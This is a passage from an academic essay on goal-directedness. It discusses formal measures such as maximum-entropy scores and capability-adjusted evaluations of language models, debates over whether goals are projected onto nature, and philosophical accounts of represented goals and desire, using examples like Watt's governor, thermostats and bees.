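Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compared two kinds of explanation for a path through a small grid world. A device maps what has happened so far directly to actions, while an agent has a utility function and acts to satisfy it. They gave simpler explanations a higher starting probability, then updated the probabilities using the observed path. Running in circles was classified as device-like, and heading straight for a particular zone as agent-like.

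### A score in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that works on any causal model, meaning a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The user picks a decision variable, such as which branch a robot takes, and a utility function, such as 1 for the depot branch and 0 for the other. To work out what behaviour to expect given this utility function, they consider every level of success the robot could have, since goal-directed systems can be clumsy. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid assuming anything more about the robot.

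For a single decision, these policies choose option *a* with probability

*P*(*a*) = e^(*βU*(*a*)) / Σ e^(*βU*(*a′*)),

where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of option *a*, and the sum runs over all the options. The number *β* expresses how reliably the robot pursues the utility. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, at large *β* it nearly always picks the best option, and at negative *β* it tends to avoid it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is the amount by which the best-fitting of these policies predicts the actual choices better than chance:

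MEG = max over *β* of the average of [log *P*(choice) − log(1/*n*)],

with *n* options to choose from. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

Suppose a robot takes the depot branch at 90 of 100 two-way forks. The best fit gives that branch a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to *β* = ln 9, or about 2.2. The score per fork is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits. Over the 100 forks, the robot scores about 53 bits, so its choices are roughly 10¹⁶ times as probable on the best-fitting goal hypothesis as on coin-tossing. A robot that takes the depot branch at 50 forks scores 0, and one that takes it at all 100 scores 1 bit per fork.

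In the paper's example, a mouse moves toward cheese 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69 using natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits out of 1. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting *β* halves. The score is zero if the decision can't affect the utility.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this, arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. They note that one could make the score negative when performance is worse than random.

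If goals can be defined over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy scores perfectly on the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces, so scoring a language model on goals about its own text would be uninformative. One answer to this triviality problem is to choose target variables that leave out the system's actions. For example, a utility function defined only on where a robot ends up can't reward particular turns. But if the variables included the robot's position at every second, the utility function could reward those turns again.

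The measure also compares the goal hypothesis only with chance, not with a mechanical description. If the direction in which a marble rolls counts as its decision, a marble in a bowl gets the maximum score for wanting to be at the bottom. Dennett's standard requires the goal hypothesis to predict better than the best simple alternative, which for the marble is gravity. Orseau and his co-authors come closer to testing that.

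Another limit is that the score depends on the conditions under which one observes the system. On ordinary mornings, the line follower, the turn-list robot and the map robot all score 1 bit with respect to the depot at every two-way fork. If someone repainted the line at random each night, so that at one fork it led to the depot on only half the mornings, the line follower's score there would fall to 0, while the map robot's would stay at 1. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from those that happen to fit familiar conditions, but leave this to future work.

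They also prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. So if the map robot can affect deliveries only by where it ends up, it is at least as goal-directed toward reaching the depot as toward delivering parcels. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without tracing the effects of the robot's decisions into the distant future, but can't tell from the score which of the two outcomes the robot pursues for its own sake.

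### Allowing for ability

A robot with a poor camera may miss turnings that it is, so to speak, trying to take. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given the system's abilities − random performance),

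where each performance is an average. A score of 1 means that the system uses its abilities fully, even if it does the task badly. A score above 1 means that the experimenter underestimated those abilities. The table applies both measures to robots at 100 two-way forks, on the assumption that each robot can see well enough to take the depot branch at 90.

| Depot branches taken | MEG, bits per fork | Capability-adjusted score |
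|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.25 (its ability was underestimated) |
| 90 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 70 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.53 | −1 |

The difficult part is finding out what a system could do if it used its abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts and tested language models on each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three to five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so repeated measurements helped. Another test asked only for the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate 10,000 towers and estimate how tall the model's towers would be if it measured as carefully as it had in that test. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average,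 and always choosing the two tallest would give an average of 17.5 cm. A model that builds a 16 cm tower when its measuring ability would allow 17 cm scores 0.5, because it achieves half the possible gain over random choice.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since superseded, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower.

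The score differed from success at the task. When models had to plan two towers of equal height and then build them, none was perfect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built about as well in the full task as when tested on building alone. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were excellent when tested on building alone but no better than the others at the full task. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across the four main tasks. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved performance and asking it "why bother" reduced it, but encouragement did not come close to closing the gap.

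Everitt and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model rather than of the task. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, however, so the evidence is limited. They also note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. A low score could then mean that a model is also pursuing something else, much as a person balances a task against saving energy. Because the experimenter supplies the goal in the prompt, this measure shows how fully a system works toward an assigned goal, but not what other goals it has.

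### No cheese, which cheese, and two mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that measures of this kind can be objective. Several of their objections start from the example of the mouse and the cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard first imagine a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive, because it counts any agent as goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. This objection fails against the formula itself, which gives the mouse a score of zero when nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard concede the zero score in a footnote, but reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But the behaviours are equal only in that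 none of them provides evidence of a goal. The same answer applies to their examples of a stone that can't move and a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes.

The missing cheese does cause the opposite problem. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze also scores zero, although it may be looking for cheese, just as Scheffler's cat was waiting for a mouse at an empty mousehole. The score from a single empty maze is therefore uninformative, but an experimenter can get round this by scoring the mouse over many mazes, some of which contain cheese.

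Their second objection concerns how finely to specify a goal, which was also a problem with the cat's crouch. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a high score identifies *the* goal, and an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues strengthens it. They computed the best policies for a small grid world in which the rewarded region covered one, two, three or four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming. When they let the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the algorithm could find a function that rewarded only the squares nearest the start. That function predicted the behaviour better than the true reward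 did. Some specifications are still better than others, because further experiments can rule some out, as they can for the cat.

The third objection involves a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they move at the same time. Each mouse's decision then affects the other's, so the causal model contains a cycle and the usual calculations don't work. Researchers can use game theory instead, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. It also becomes recursive. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or just bad at following a scent.

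This is mostly a practical difficulty. Two animals can't each react to a choice the other is making at that same instant. If each reacts to the other's previous move, the arrows run forward in time and don't form a circle. To score one mouse, the experimenter can treat the other's way of reacting as part of the surroundings, without working out the best strategy for both. But she needs to know how the second mouse would react to moves the first never made. MacDermott and colleagues admit their method requires running different policies in the environment and may be intractable in large settings.

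Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these cases that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and so can't be an objective measure of goal-directedness. The score does depend on a model, but speed also depends on a reference frame, and two people who choose the same frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, two researchers who agree on the variables, the utility function and the range of conditions will get the same score in bits. But the score doesn't show whether they have chosen the variables that matter to the mouse.

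### Do people project goals onto nature?

Okasha's fallback view, a kind that philosophers call projectivism, is that people project goals onto nature. Biologists and philosophers have called many different processes goal-directed, including a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's change into a frog, an immune system's production of T cells, and a person writing an article. Finding out how a salamander regrows a limb does not help explain how a salmon finds its stream. The term "goal-directed" is also rare in general biology, whereas biologists use "function" constantly. Okasha suggests that our reaction to these processes may be what unites them. They look to us as they would if something were consciously aiming at a goal, or if someone had designed them with one in mind.

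People do attribute goals to things that have none. In Death Valley, heavy stones leave long, nearly straight parallel tracks, as if they were heading somewhere by the shortest route. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (Varella, 2018) gives this as an example of seeing purpose in mere physics. Researchers found that light winds move the stones when thin sheets of ice melt.

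In the best-known experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) showed students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film in almost purely geometrical terms. The others described living things, mostly people, who chased, fought and hid.

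Even before they can speak, infants seem to predict behavior by attributing goals. Experimenters measure how long infants look at an event and treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed five-month-olds a box that moved by itself and repeatedly went to one of two objects. After the experimenters swapped the objects' positions, the infants looked longer when the box went to the other object than when it changed direction to reach the same one.

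György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their co-authors (1995) tested whether one-year-olds also expect a moving shape to take a sensible route. The infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it took a new, straight path. A comparison group, which had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way, showed no such difference. In 1999, the team reported similar results from nine-month-olds, even without cues that the circle moved by itself, so self-propulsion doesn't seem to be necessary for this expectation.

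Adults are more divided when the object is a robot. Serena Marchesi and her co-authors (2019) showed 106 people 34 scenarios, each a series of photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. For each scenario, participants moved a slider between an explanation of the robot's behavior in terms of mechanisms and one in terms of mental states. On a scale from 0 (mechanical) to 100 (mental), the average was about 41. People leaned toward mechanism overall, but favored mental explanations for some scenarios. Because they had to choose between two ready-made descriptions, a high rating may show only that they found the mental one convenient, which Dennett would consider an acceptable reason to use it.

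These studies support projectivism's claim that people readily see goals and start doing so early. They don't show that the goals are never there. Varella mentions a museum in Japan with more than 1,700 rocks that resemble human faces, but seeing faces in rocks is no evidence that people don't have faces. Heider and Simmel's shapes had no goals, so every attribution to them was false by design, and the experiment couldn't measure how often people are right about things that do have goals. The film's makers had also arranged the movements to look like a chase, and the students recognised the intended chase.

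A detector biased toward seeing goals can still be useful. Varella argues that evolution set our systems for detecting design, goals and beliefs to overreact, because this avoided harm. If missing a predator does 100 times as much harm as running needlessly from a rustle in the grass, an animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 101. Such an animal will usually be running from nothing, but it will still run more often when a predator is there. To find out how well people detect goals, an experimenter would have to compare their answers about systems with and without goals, which requires another way to tell which systems have them.

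Okasha's argument is about what the goal-directed processes have in common. The bias is relevant here because it could explain why people group a tadpole with a novelist even if the two share nothing else of interest. But the experiments can't show that the processes share nothing else, because that depends on what is inside tadpoles and novelists.

Experiments can also show that a particular attribution is wrong. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours around obstacles when hunting and lose sight of the prey on the way. Before setting off, they appear to study the ground, and observers readily conclude that they are planning a route. But experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb in which horizontal lines in their field of vision determine which way they move at each moment.

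## Conceptual arguments: when a system represents its goal

If a state inside a salmon stands for the stream where the fish hatched, that state can guide the fish to the place even after the stream has dried up. The state also exists before the journey begins, so we don't have to suppose that the salmon's later arrival causes it to swim.

This is much of the appeal of what Nagel called the intentional view, on which the clearest case of goal-directedness is an agent consciously pursuing a goal it represents mentally. Okasha reports that Nagel accepted that the view avoids backward causation but rejected it as a general account, because many goal-directed systems can't have intentions or beliefs. According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr kept the term "purposive behavior" for actions an animal performs to reach a goal it represents mentally. For processes such as an embryo's development,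 Mayr appealed instead to a program, chiefly a genetic one, that encodes the endpoint. Because the program exists before the process starts, this explanation also avoids backward causation.

Nagel objected that nobody can observe such a program, so people must judge goal-directedness by something else. Okasha answers that how we recognise a thing doesn't settle what makes it that thing. A stronger objection of Nagel's to Mayr's account is that a program also controls the knee jerk, which few people would call goal-directed. Instructions can lead to an endpoint without standing for it. For example, "church, right" helps the turn-list robot reach the depot but doesn't stand for it.

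A represented goal also determines what counts as failure. After the depot moves, the map robot drives to an empty yard at junction 14. The robot has failed if its destination entry stands for the depot, but if the entry stands for the junction, the robot has succeeded and the company's plan has failed.

But a system can make mistakes without representing a goal. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) separates being goal-directed from having a goal, and blood clotting is one of its main examples. Clotting should begin when an injury damages a vessel, but platelets detect the injury only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids on the protein collagen that an injury reliably exposes. The paper calls such a cue a marker. A clot that blocks an artery when there was no bleeding to stop is a mistake, and we can explain it without supposing that platelets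 represent a healed vessel. A system that does represent a goal can also fail in a more specific way, when the world doesn't match a condition that the system itself stores.

### What the state has to do

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes descriptive states, which carry information about the world, from directive states, which shape what a system does. A descriptive representation is true or false, and a directive one is satisfied or unsatisfied. The map robot's record that a road is 5 km long is false if the road is 6 km long. While the robot is still at junction 3, its entry "junction 14" is unsatisfied rather than false.

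A represented goal must be able to exist while the condition it stands for doesn't hold. It must also guide action because of what it stands for, and most of the disagreement is about this second requirement. The philosopher William Ramsey insisted on this in 2007, when he asked for a "job description" of representations, meaning an account of how a state's content bears on what the system does with it. He thought many scientists used too weak a standard, because they counted anything that reliably responds to a condition as a representation of it. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but we don't say its job is to represent them.

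Ramsey's examples were nearly all of descriptive states. Ward argues that we make the corresponding mistake about directive states when we treat a mere trigger, which reliably causes one behaviour, as a command. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle becomes more likely to contract, but in her view the firing doesn't represent a command to contract. She borrows another example from Carolyn Price: the heart's squeezing distributes oxygen around the body, but it isn't an instruction to the blood.

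Talk of goals is supposed to explain how a system achieves the same outcome when conditions vary, and Ward bases her own test on this. If a state always produces the same movement, the movement explains the result and the state's content adds nothing to the explanation. She therefore counts a directive state as a representation only if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and isn't tied to any particular behaviour. "Red gate, stop" always makes the turn-list robot brake, so it fails. "Junction 14" makes the map robot turn left from one street and right from another, so it isn't tied to one behaviour. The contribution has to be specific to rule out things like a car's ignition key, which contributes to arrivals by every route but contributes as much to reaching the quarry as to reaching the depot.

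### Where the content comes from

Ramsey separated the question of whether a state works as a representation from the question of what it represents. Philosophers have mostly answered the second question by looking at how the state came to have its present role.

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), used learning to explain how internal states come to represent things and be directed at goals. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when a light is on. One state of its brain occurs when the light is on, and another, hunger, makes food rewarding. Because pressing in the light brings food, both states come to cause pressing. The first acquires this role because it indicated the light, so it represents the light. Hunger acquires it because pressing led to food, so it is directed at food. In a thermostat, a metal strip that bends with temperature controls the heater because an engineer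 connected them. The engineer did so because the strip indicates temperature, but the thermostat learned nothing. Dretske said much the same of inborn reflexes, with natural selection in place of the engineer.

On Ruth Millikan's account, natural selection can give a representation its content. In a 1995 paper, she described states that both report a fact and direct a response to it, and named them "pushmi-pullyu" representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance, for example, reports where nectar is and sends other bees there. Its directive content is that bees go to the nectar, because earlier dances helped bees survive by having that effect, which is why bees still dance. The directive can go unfulfilled if a bird eats the bees on the way. Millikan thought such states were simpler than separate descriptions and directives, because an animal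 can act on them without inference. The map robot's entry is of the more complex kind, since it leads to a turn only after the program combines it with the map.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 account starts from outcomes that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. Such an outcome sets a standard of success if someone designed the system to produce it, or if natural selection, learning or its contribution to the organism's persistence has stabilised it. Roughly, a state directs the system toward a condition if bringing about that condition explains how the system achieves those outcomes.

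The three accounts differ about an exact copy of the map robot that forms by accident. For Millikan, the copy's entry has no content, because it has no history of selection or design. For Dretske and Shea, it has none yet, though Shea thought that a simple system could soon acquire content by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, holds that a state represents if it carries information that a controller uses, however the controller arose. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also reject evolutionary history as the source of the relevant standards, but look for them in how a system maintains itself. A delivery robot that doesn't maintain itself would presumably fall short of those standards, however it was made.

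The copy would drive as the original does, and changing its entry would change its route in the same way, so we don't need the robot's history to show that the entry guides it. The history is more useful for deciding whether arriving at the empty yard was a success.

### Zero, twenty degrees and junction 14

Suppose one programmer stores a zero in the line follower's memory and has the robot compute *e* = 0 − *y* and steer by 0.5*e*, while another has it steer directly by −0.5*y*. The two robots steer identically, and both have the reference value zero. But only the first has a stored number that someone could change to 3 to make it drive 3 cm to the side of the line. A system can therefore have a reference value without having any state that represents it.

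*Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) describes a frog reflex as control. Nineteenth-century physiologists cut frogs' spinal cords and put acid on their skin, and the frogs wiped it off. Yin suggests that the frog has a reference signal for acid close to zero. The wiping is consistent with that, but also with a connection that triggers wiping whenever there is acid.

A thermostat's dial setting arguably represents a goal. Yin calls the set temperature "a representation of a future state", and points out that it contains no information about what the thermostat should do. At a setting of 25 °C, the heater comes on in a room at 10 °C and stays off in a room at 30 °C. The setting stands for a temperature at which heating would stop, which is not quite a "future state", because a room with its windows open may never reach it. The printed numbers play no part in controlling the heater. If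 someone slides the paper scale round by five degrees, the room stays as warm as before.

On a generous reading, the thermostat's setting passes Ward's test because it contributes to the same temperature both by turning the heater on and by turning it off. But the rod that joins a toilet tank's float to its valve also passes, since its length keeps the water at one level both by letting water in and by shutting it off. Even the shape of a bowl would pass, as it brings a marble to the same spot by rolling it left or right. The history of these parts doesn't exclude the rod, because its designer chose the length for its effect, just as the thermostat's designer chose the range of the dial. Unlike the rod's length, the dial's setting varies in normal use while the rest of the mechanism stays the same. This is a difference of degree, since a plumber can adjust the rod.

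In other cases, one part of a system resets the reference of another. During a fever, signals from the immune system raise the temperature the body defends, so a patient may shiver at 38 °C. Millikan could say that the raised setting directs the body to warm up, because warming up helped earlier animals fight infection. Dretske would deny that the setting's content explains the shivering, because the patient didn't learn the response. Physiologists also disagree about whether the body stores a set temperature or has several separate control loops that together settle at one.

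Yin thinks that internal reference signals are the chief difference between organisms and existing machines, because a user sets a thermostat but nobody can directly set an animal's references. Adaptive cruise control, which many cars now have, makes this difference less clear, because it lowers its own target speed behind a slow lorry without the driver doing anything. Who sets a reference may matter to whose goal it is, but a setting can represent 60 km/h whether the driver or the car chose it.

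The map robot's destination entry is the easiest case, because it passes Ward's test without a generous reading. Dretske would still say the entry's content comes from the programmer, because the robot didn't learn it.

### The governor on a steam engine

In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that good control may need no representations. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed steady while the load and boiler pressure varied. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. As it slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

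Let *φ* be the angle between an arm and the spindle, *l* the length of the arm, Ω the spindle's speed in radians per second, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* a measure of friction. The angle then accelerates at

*φ″* = Ω² sin *φ* cos *φ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *φ* − *rφ′*,

where *φ′* is its rate of change. The terms describe, in order, the outward swing of the spinning balls, the pull of gravity and the drag of the hinges. At a steady speed the arms are still relative to the spindle, so cos *φ* = *g*/(*l*Ω²). With arms 40 cm long, the angle is about 47° at 57 revolutions per minute and 60° at 67.

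In *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, Wheeler (1993) reports van Gelder's comparison of Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one. The computational governor measures the engine's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, and starts again. Its parts pass representations of speed and pressure to one another. Watt's governor has no separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting.

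Van Gelder rejected the obvious reply that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. He argued that the angle is a cause of the speed as well as an effect, and that the two match only when the engine is running steadily. If a load drops away and the spindle jumps from 57 to 67 revolutions per minute, the arms are at first still at 47°. The governor matters most at such moments. He preferred to call the engine and the governor coupled, meaning that at every moment the engine's speed affects how the arms move, and the arms' angle affects how the speed changes. He thought this relationship was too subtle for the concept of representation to describe. He also argued that a pair of differential equations explains the whole process, so talk of representation adds nothing.

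The argument from two-way causation proves too much, because it would also apply to a speedometer. When a driver eases off the pedal because the speedometer reads 70, the reading is both an effect and a cause of her speed. It still indicates how fast she is going, even though the needle may lag a little.

Bechtel answers the point about equations by asking why Watt put the arms there. The valve can't respond to rotation directly, and the arms turn the engine's speed into a movement that the linkage can use. So the arms carry information about the speed, and the valve uses it. Bechtel takes these two relations to be what representation requires. To answer the worry about lag, he uses a calculation by Nielsen, who solved the equation to get the engine's speed at any instant from the arms' angle, velocity and acceleration together. In the example, just after the jump, the arms are at 47° and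 accelerating at about 6.5 radians per second squared, which fits only a speed of 67 revolutions per minute.

Nielsen's calculation shows that the arms' motion carries the information, but not that the valve uses all of it. The linkage is rigid, so the arms' angle alone determines how far the valve is open. An earlier reply by Bechtel is more convincing here. Following Millikan, he argued that a state can represent something even if it rarely or never matches it exactly.

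Ramsey's demand is harder to meet. He called states that merely respond to a condition and pass on its effects "relay switches", and the arms seem to fit that description. Critics of Bechtel's approach also say that calling the arms a representation helps people study the machine, but that the machine itself contains only moving parts. Bechtel replies that the arms regulate the engine and can't do so without carrying information about it. That seems true, but it shows only that the valve uses information, which Ramsey would not accept as enough for representation.

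Bechtel's main example, the daily clock inside cells, comes closer to what Ramsey wanted. In an early model of the fruit fly's clock, a protein called PER builds up, enters the cell nucleus and suppresses the gene that produces it. As the protein breaks down, the gene becomes active again, and the cycle takes about 24 hours. Unlike the governor's arms, which drop when the engine stops, the clock keeps running without daylight or temperature changes, so it can stand in for the time of day when the animal has no outside cue.

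### Is there a desired speed in the governor?

Even if the arms represent how fast the engine is running, it doesn't follow that anything represents how fast it should run. The computational governor has a state that represents the desired speed, and it compares the measured speed with this. Watt's governor makes no such comparison. The speed it holds depends on the arms, the gearing, the linkage, the boiler pressure and the load.

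Suppose that when the governor's arms are at 60°, the valve lets through enough steam to keep the spindle at 67 revolutions per minute under the usual load. If someone connects more machines, the engine needs more steam, and the valve opens wide enough only when the arms drop to 55°. The spindle then settles at about 62 revolutions per minute. The mill owner may still want 67, but no part of the governor stores that number, just as no part of the line follower represents the depot.

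A mechanic could restore the old speed by adjusting a rod in the linkage, so one might say that the rod's length represents the desired speed. But the case for saying so is no better than it is for the rod in the toilet tank. Van Gelder's example is therefore a stronger argument against represented goals than against representation in general. The governor shows that a machine can hold a quantity nearly steady for years while representing, at most, the quantity's current value.

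### Robots built from layers of reflexes

In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors without a central planner. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes one called Allen. Its lowest layer keeps it from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third makes it explore distant places. A higher layer acts only when the one below it isn't busy. Müller notes that Allen has no model of the world that it could use for goals or planning, though one could say that the states of its logic gates represent states of the world.

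In a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with his 1991 paper, Brooks says that his robots may contain partial models of the world. But he rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine".

No part of his robot Herbert, which collected drink cans from offices, had to store the plan "find a can, reach, grasp", because each result cued the next action. Its arm began searching for a can when its wheels had stopped. Its hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between its fingers, whichever behaviour had brought the hand there. The broken beam, like the collagen sequence in blood clotting, was a marker that normally goes with the right occasion. A pencil between the fingers would have closed the hand too. Herbert was also unreliable, and there is no record that it ever completed a whole retrieval without a fault.

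With its third layer, Allen is a less convincing example of a robot without goals. Brooks wrote in 1991 that this layer picks out a distant place, steers toward it, and corrects for detours caused by the obstacle-avoiding layer. To make those corrections, Allen has to keep some information about where it was heading. That state stands for a place the robot hasn't reached, and it produces different turns after different detours, so it meets Ward's test better than a thermostat's dial does. Allen may therefore represent a goal, even though Brooks gave it no central plan.

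Nest building raises the same issue in animals. Hill and colleagues argue that a bird must work toward an internal standard, because it has to finish the nest before the chicks can show whether the nest is good enough. But they mention research on whether birds need only simple rules, such as a fixed series of actions or responses to the current state of the nest. A bird that followed such rules would build its nest the way Herbert fetched cans. Hill and colleagues therefore don't want a definition of goal-directedness to settle in advance which mechanism birds use.

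### Four grades of represented goal

The rod, the dial and the destination entry differ by degree, so asking what else a system can do with a candidate goal is more useful than asking whether that goal is a representation.

| Grade | Example | How the goal changes | What it can guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameter | Length of a rod in Watt's governor | Someone adjusts or replaces the part | One valve |
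| Resettable reference | A thermostat's setting | A user, or another part of the system, resets it | One heater |
| Goal usable with many means | "Junction 14" | Someone enters a new destination | Any route on the map |
| Goal comparable with other goals | Depot or harbour, each with a value | Values or costs change | Any route to either place |

Saying that a fixed parameter "represents" a goal adds nothing to a description of the part, because the parameter does so little. The word starts to be useful when the reference can be reset, because the same mechanism can then keep a variable at different values, and we can predict which value from the setting. Some neurons in a fly's brain appear to provide a resettable reference for its walking direction.

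"Many means" has to involve more than varied movement. The psychologist Egon Brunswik pointed out that animals reach stable results in the world through movements that differ every time. *Some Armchair Worries about Wheeled Behavior* (Keijzer, 1998) applies this idea to robots. Yin cites a similar point by the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, that ten identical commands in a row to a trained runner's muscles would produce ten different and ugly steps. Sensory feedback makes the strides alike. But a simple loop also varies its output to suit the disturbance, as the line follower does on a sloping road. The map robot goes further, because it can use the same entry to choose a road, work out the distance left and recognise that it has arrived.

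A comparable goal also has to be weighed against others. Suppose the map robot can deliver to the depot, which is worth 10 points, or to the harbour, which is worth 6, and loses a point for each kilometre it drives. The depot is 5 km away and the harbour 2 km, so the robot chooses the depot, which nets 5 points to the harbour's 4. If the short road to the depot closes, the drive becomes 7 km and the depot nets only 3, so the robot goes to the harbour instead. The closure changes which goal the robot pursues as well as its route. Allen has several behaviours too, but it doesn't weigh them against each other, because its wiring puts avoiding obstacles first, however promising the distant place may be.

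## Conceptual arguments: what wanting requires

The map robot can hold two destinations, give each a value, and switch between them when a road closes. Most people would still hesitate to say that it wants to reach the harbour. Some might point out that it feels nothing, others that it never learned to like harbours, and others that nothing bad happens to it if it doesn't arrive. Philosophers have based theories of desire on each of these reasons.

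### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists should end up the same. If the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, he can't fix the mistake by changing the word on the list. But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective only has to correct his list.

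Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. A belief, like the detective's record, should match the world, whereas a desire, like the shopping list, is satisfied only when the world matches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) similarly compares beliefs to statements and desires to commands. The map robot has states of both kinds. It should correct a wrong road length on its map, but it shouldn't change its destination entry just because it hasn't arrived yet.

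One proposal explains this "should" causally. The world tends to cause true beliefs, and desires tend to cause a world that satisfies them. A thermostat then has both a belief and a desire, because its metal strip bends to follow the room's temperature, and the room's temperature follows the dial, which stays at 20 °C. Another proposal is that the world *ought* to conform to one's desires. This excludes the thermostat only if it is never true, for the thermostat, that the room ought to be at 20 °C. Most people would agree that this is never true, but mainly because they already think that the thermostat wants nothing.

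The causal proposal also has trouble with desires that nobody can act on, such as wanting never to have been born. Its defenders can classify these as wishes rather than desires. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) ask philosophers to re-examine direction of fit, among other assumptions about desire. Direction of fit is still a good way to find out which of a system's states is the desire-like one, but it can't establish that the system has desires.

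### Acting on what one believes

According to the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This simple form implies that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter, and that the line follower wants to be on the line. In Michael Smith's more careful version, someone who wants a thing is disposed to do whatever she *believes* will bring it about. The line follower doesn't meet this condition, because it has no beliefs about what steering does. The map robot can meet it if its map counts as a set of beliefs.

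Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief makes him nervous, and his nerves dispose him to serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, and that producing double faults isn't the function of the player's belief. Pettit (1998) says in *Desire* that accounts of this kind identify desire by what it does alongside belief, without requiring any particular feeling, so they need an account of what beliefs are and how desires combine with them.

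Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, gives a demanding one. He thinks that Dennett's intentional stance makes it too easy to have a mind, since an observer can take it toward a thermostat. On his own view, a creature has beliefs and desires only if:

- its belief states and desire states are really distinct from each other and from its perceptions;
- each is built from conceptual parts; and
- they interact in ways that depend on those parts.

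Suppose someone decides not to water her plants because she believes it will rain here today. If she had believed it would rain here next week, or somewhere else today, she would have decided to water them. The decision depends on which concepts the belief contains and how they are combined.

Carruthers argues that honeybees meet these conditions. In his example, a bee has stored the information that nectar lies 200 metres from the hive, 30° west of the sun. If it is at the hive and wants nectar, it flies 200 metres in that direction. If it is at the nectar and wants to go home, it adds 180° to the stored direction and flies at 210°. The same belief therefore leads to opposite flights, depending on which desire it combines with.

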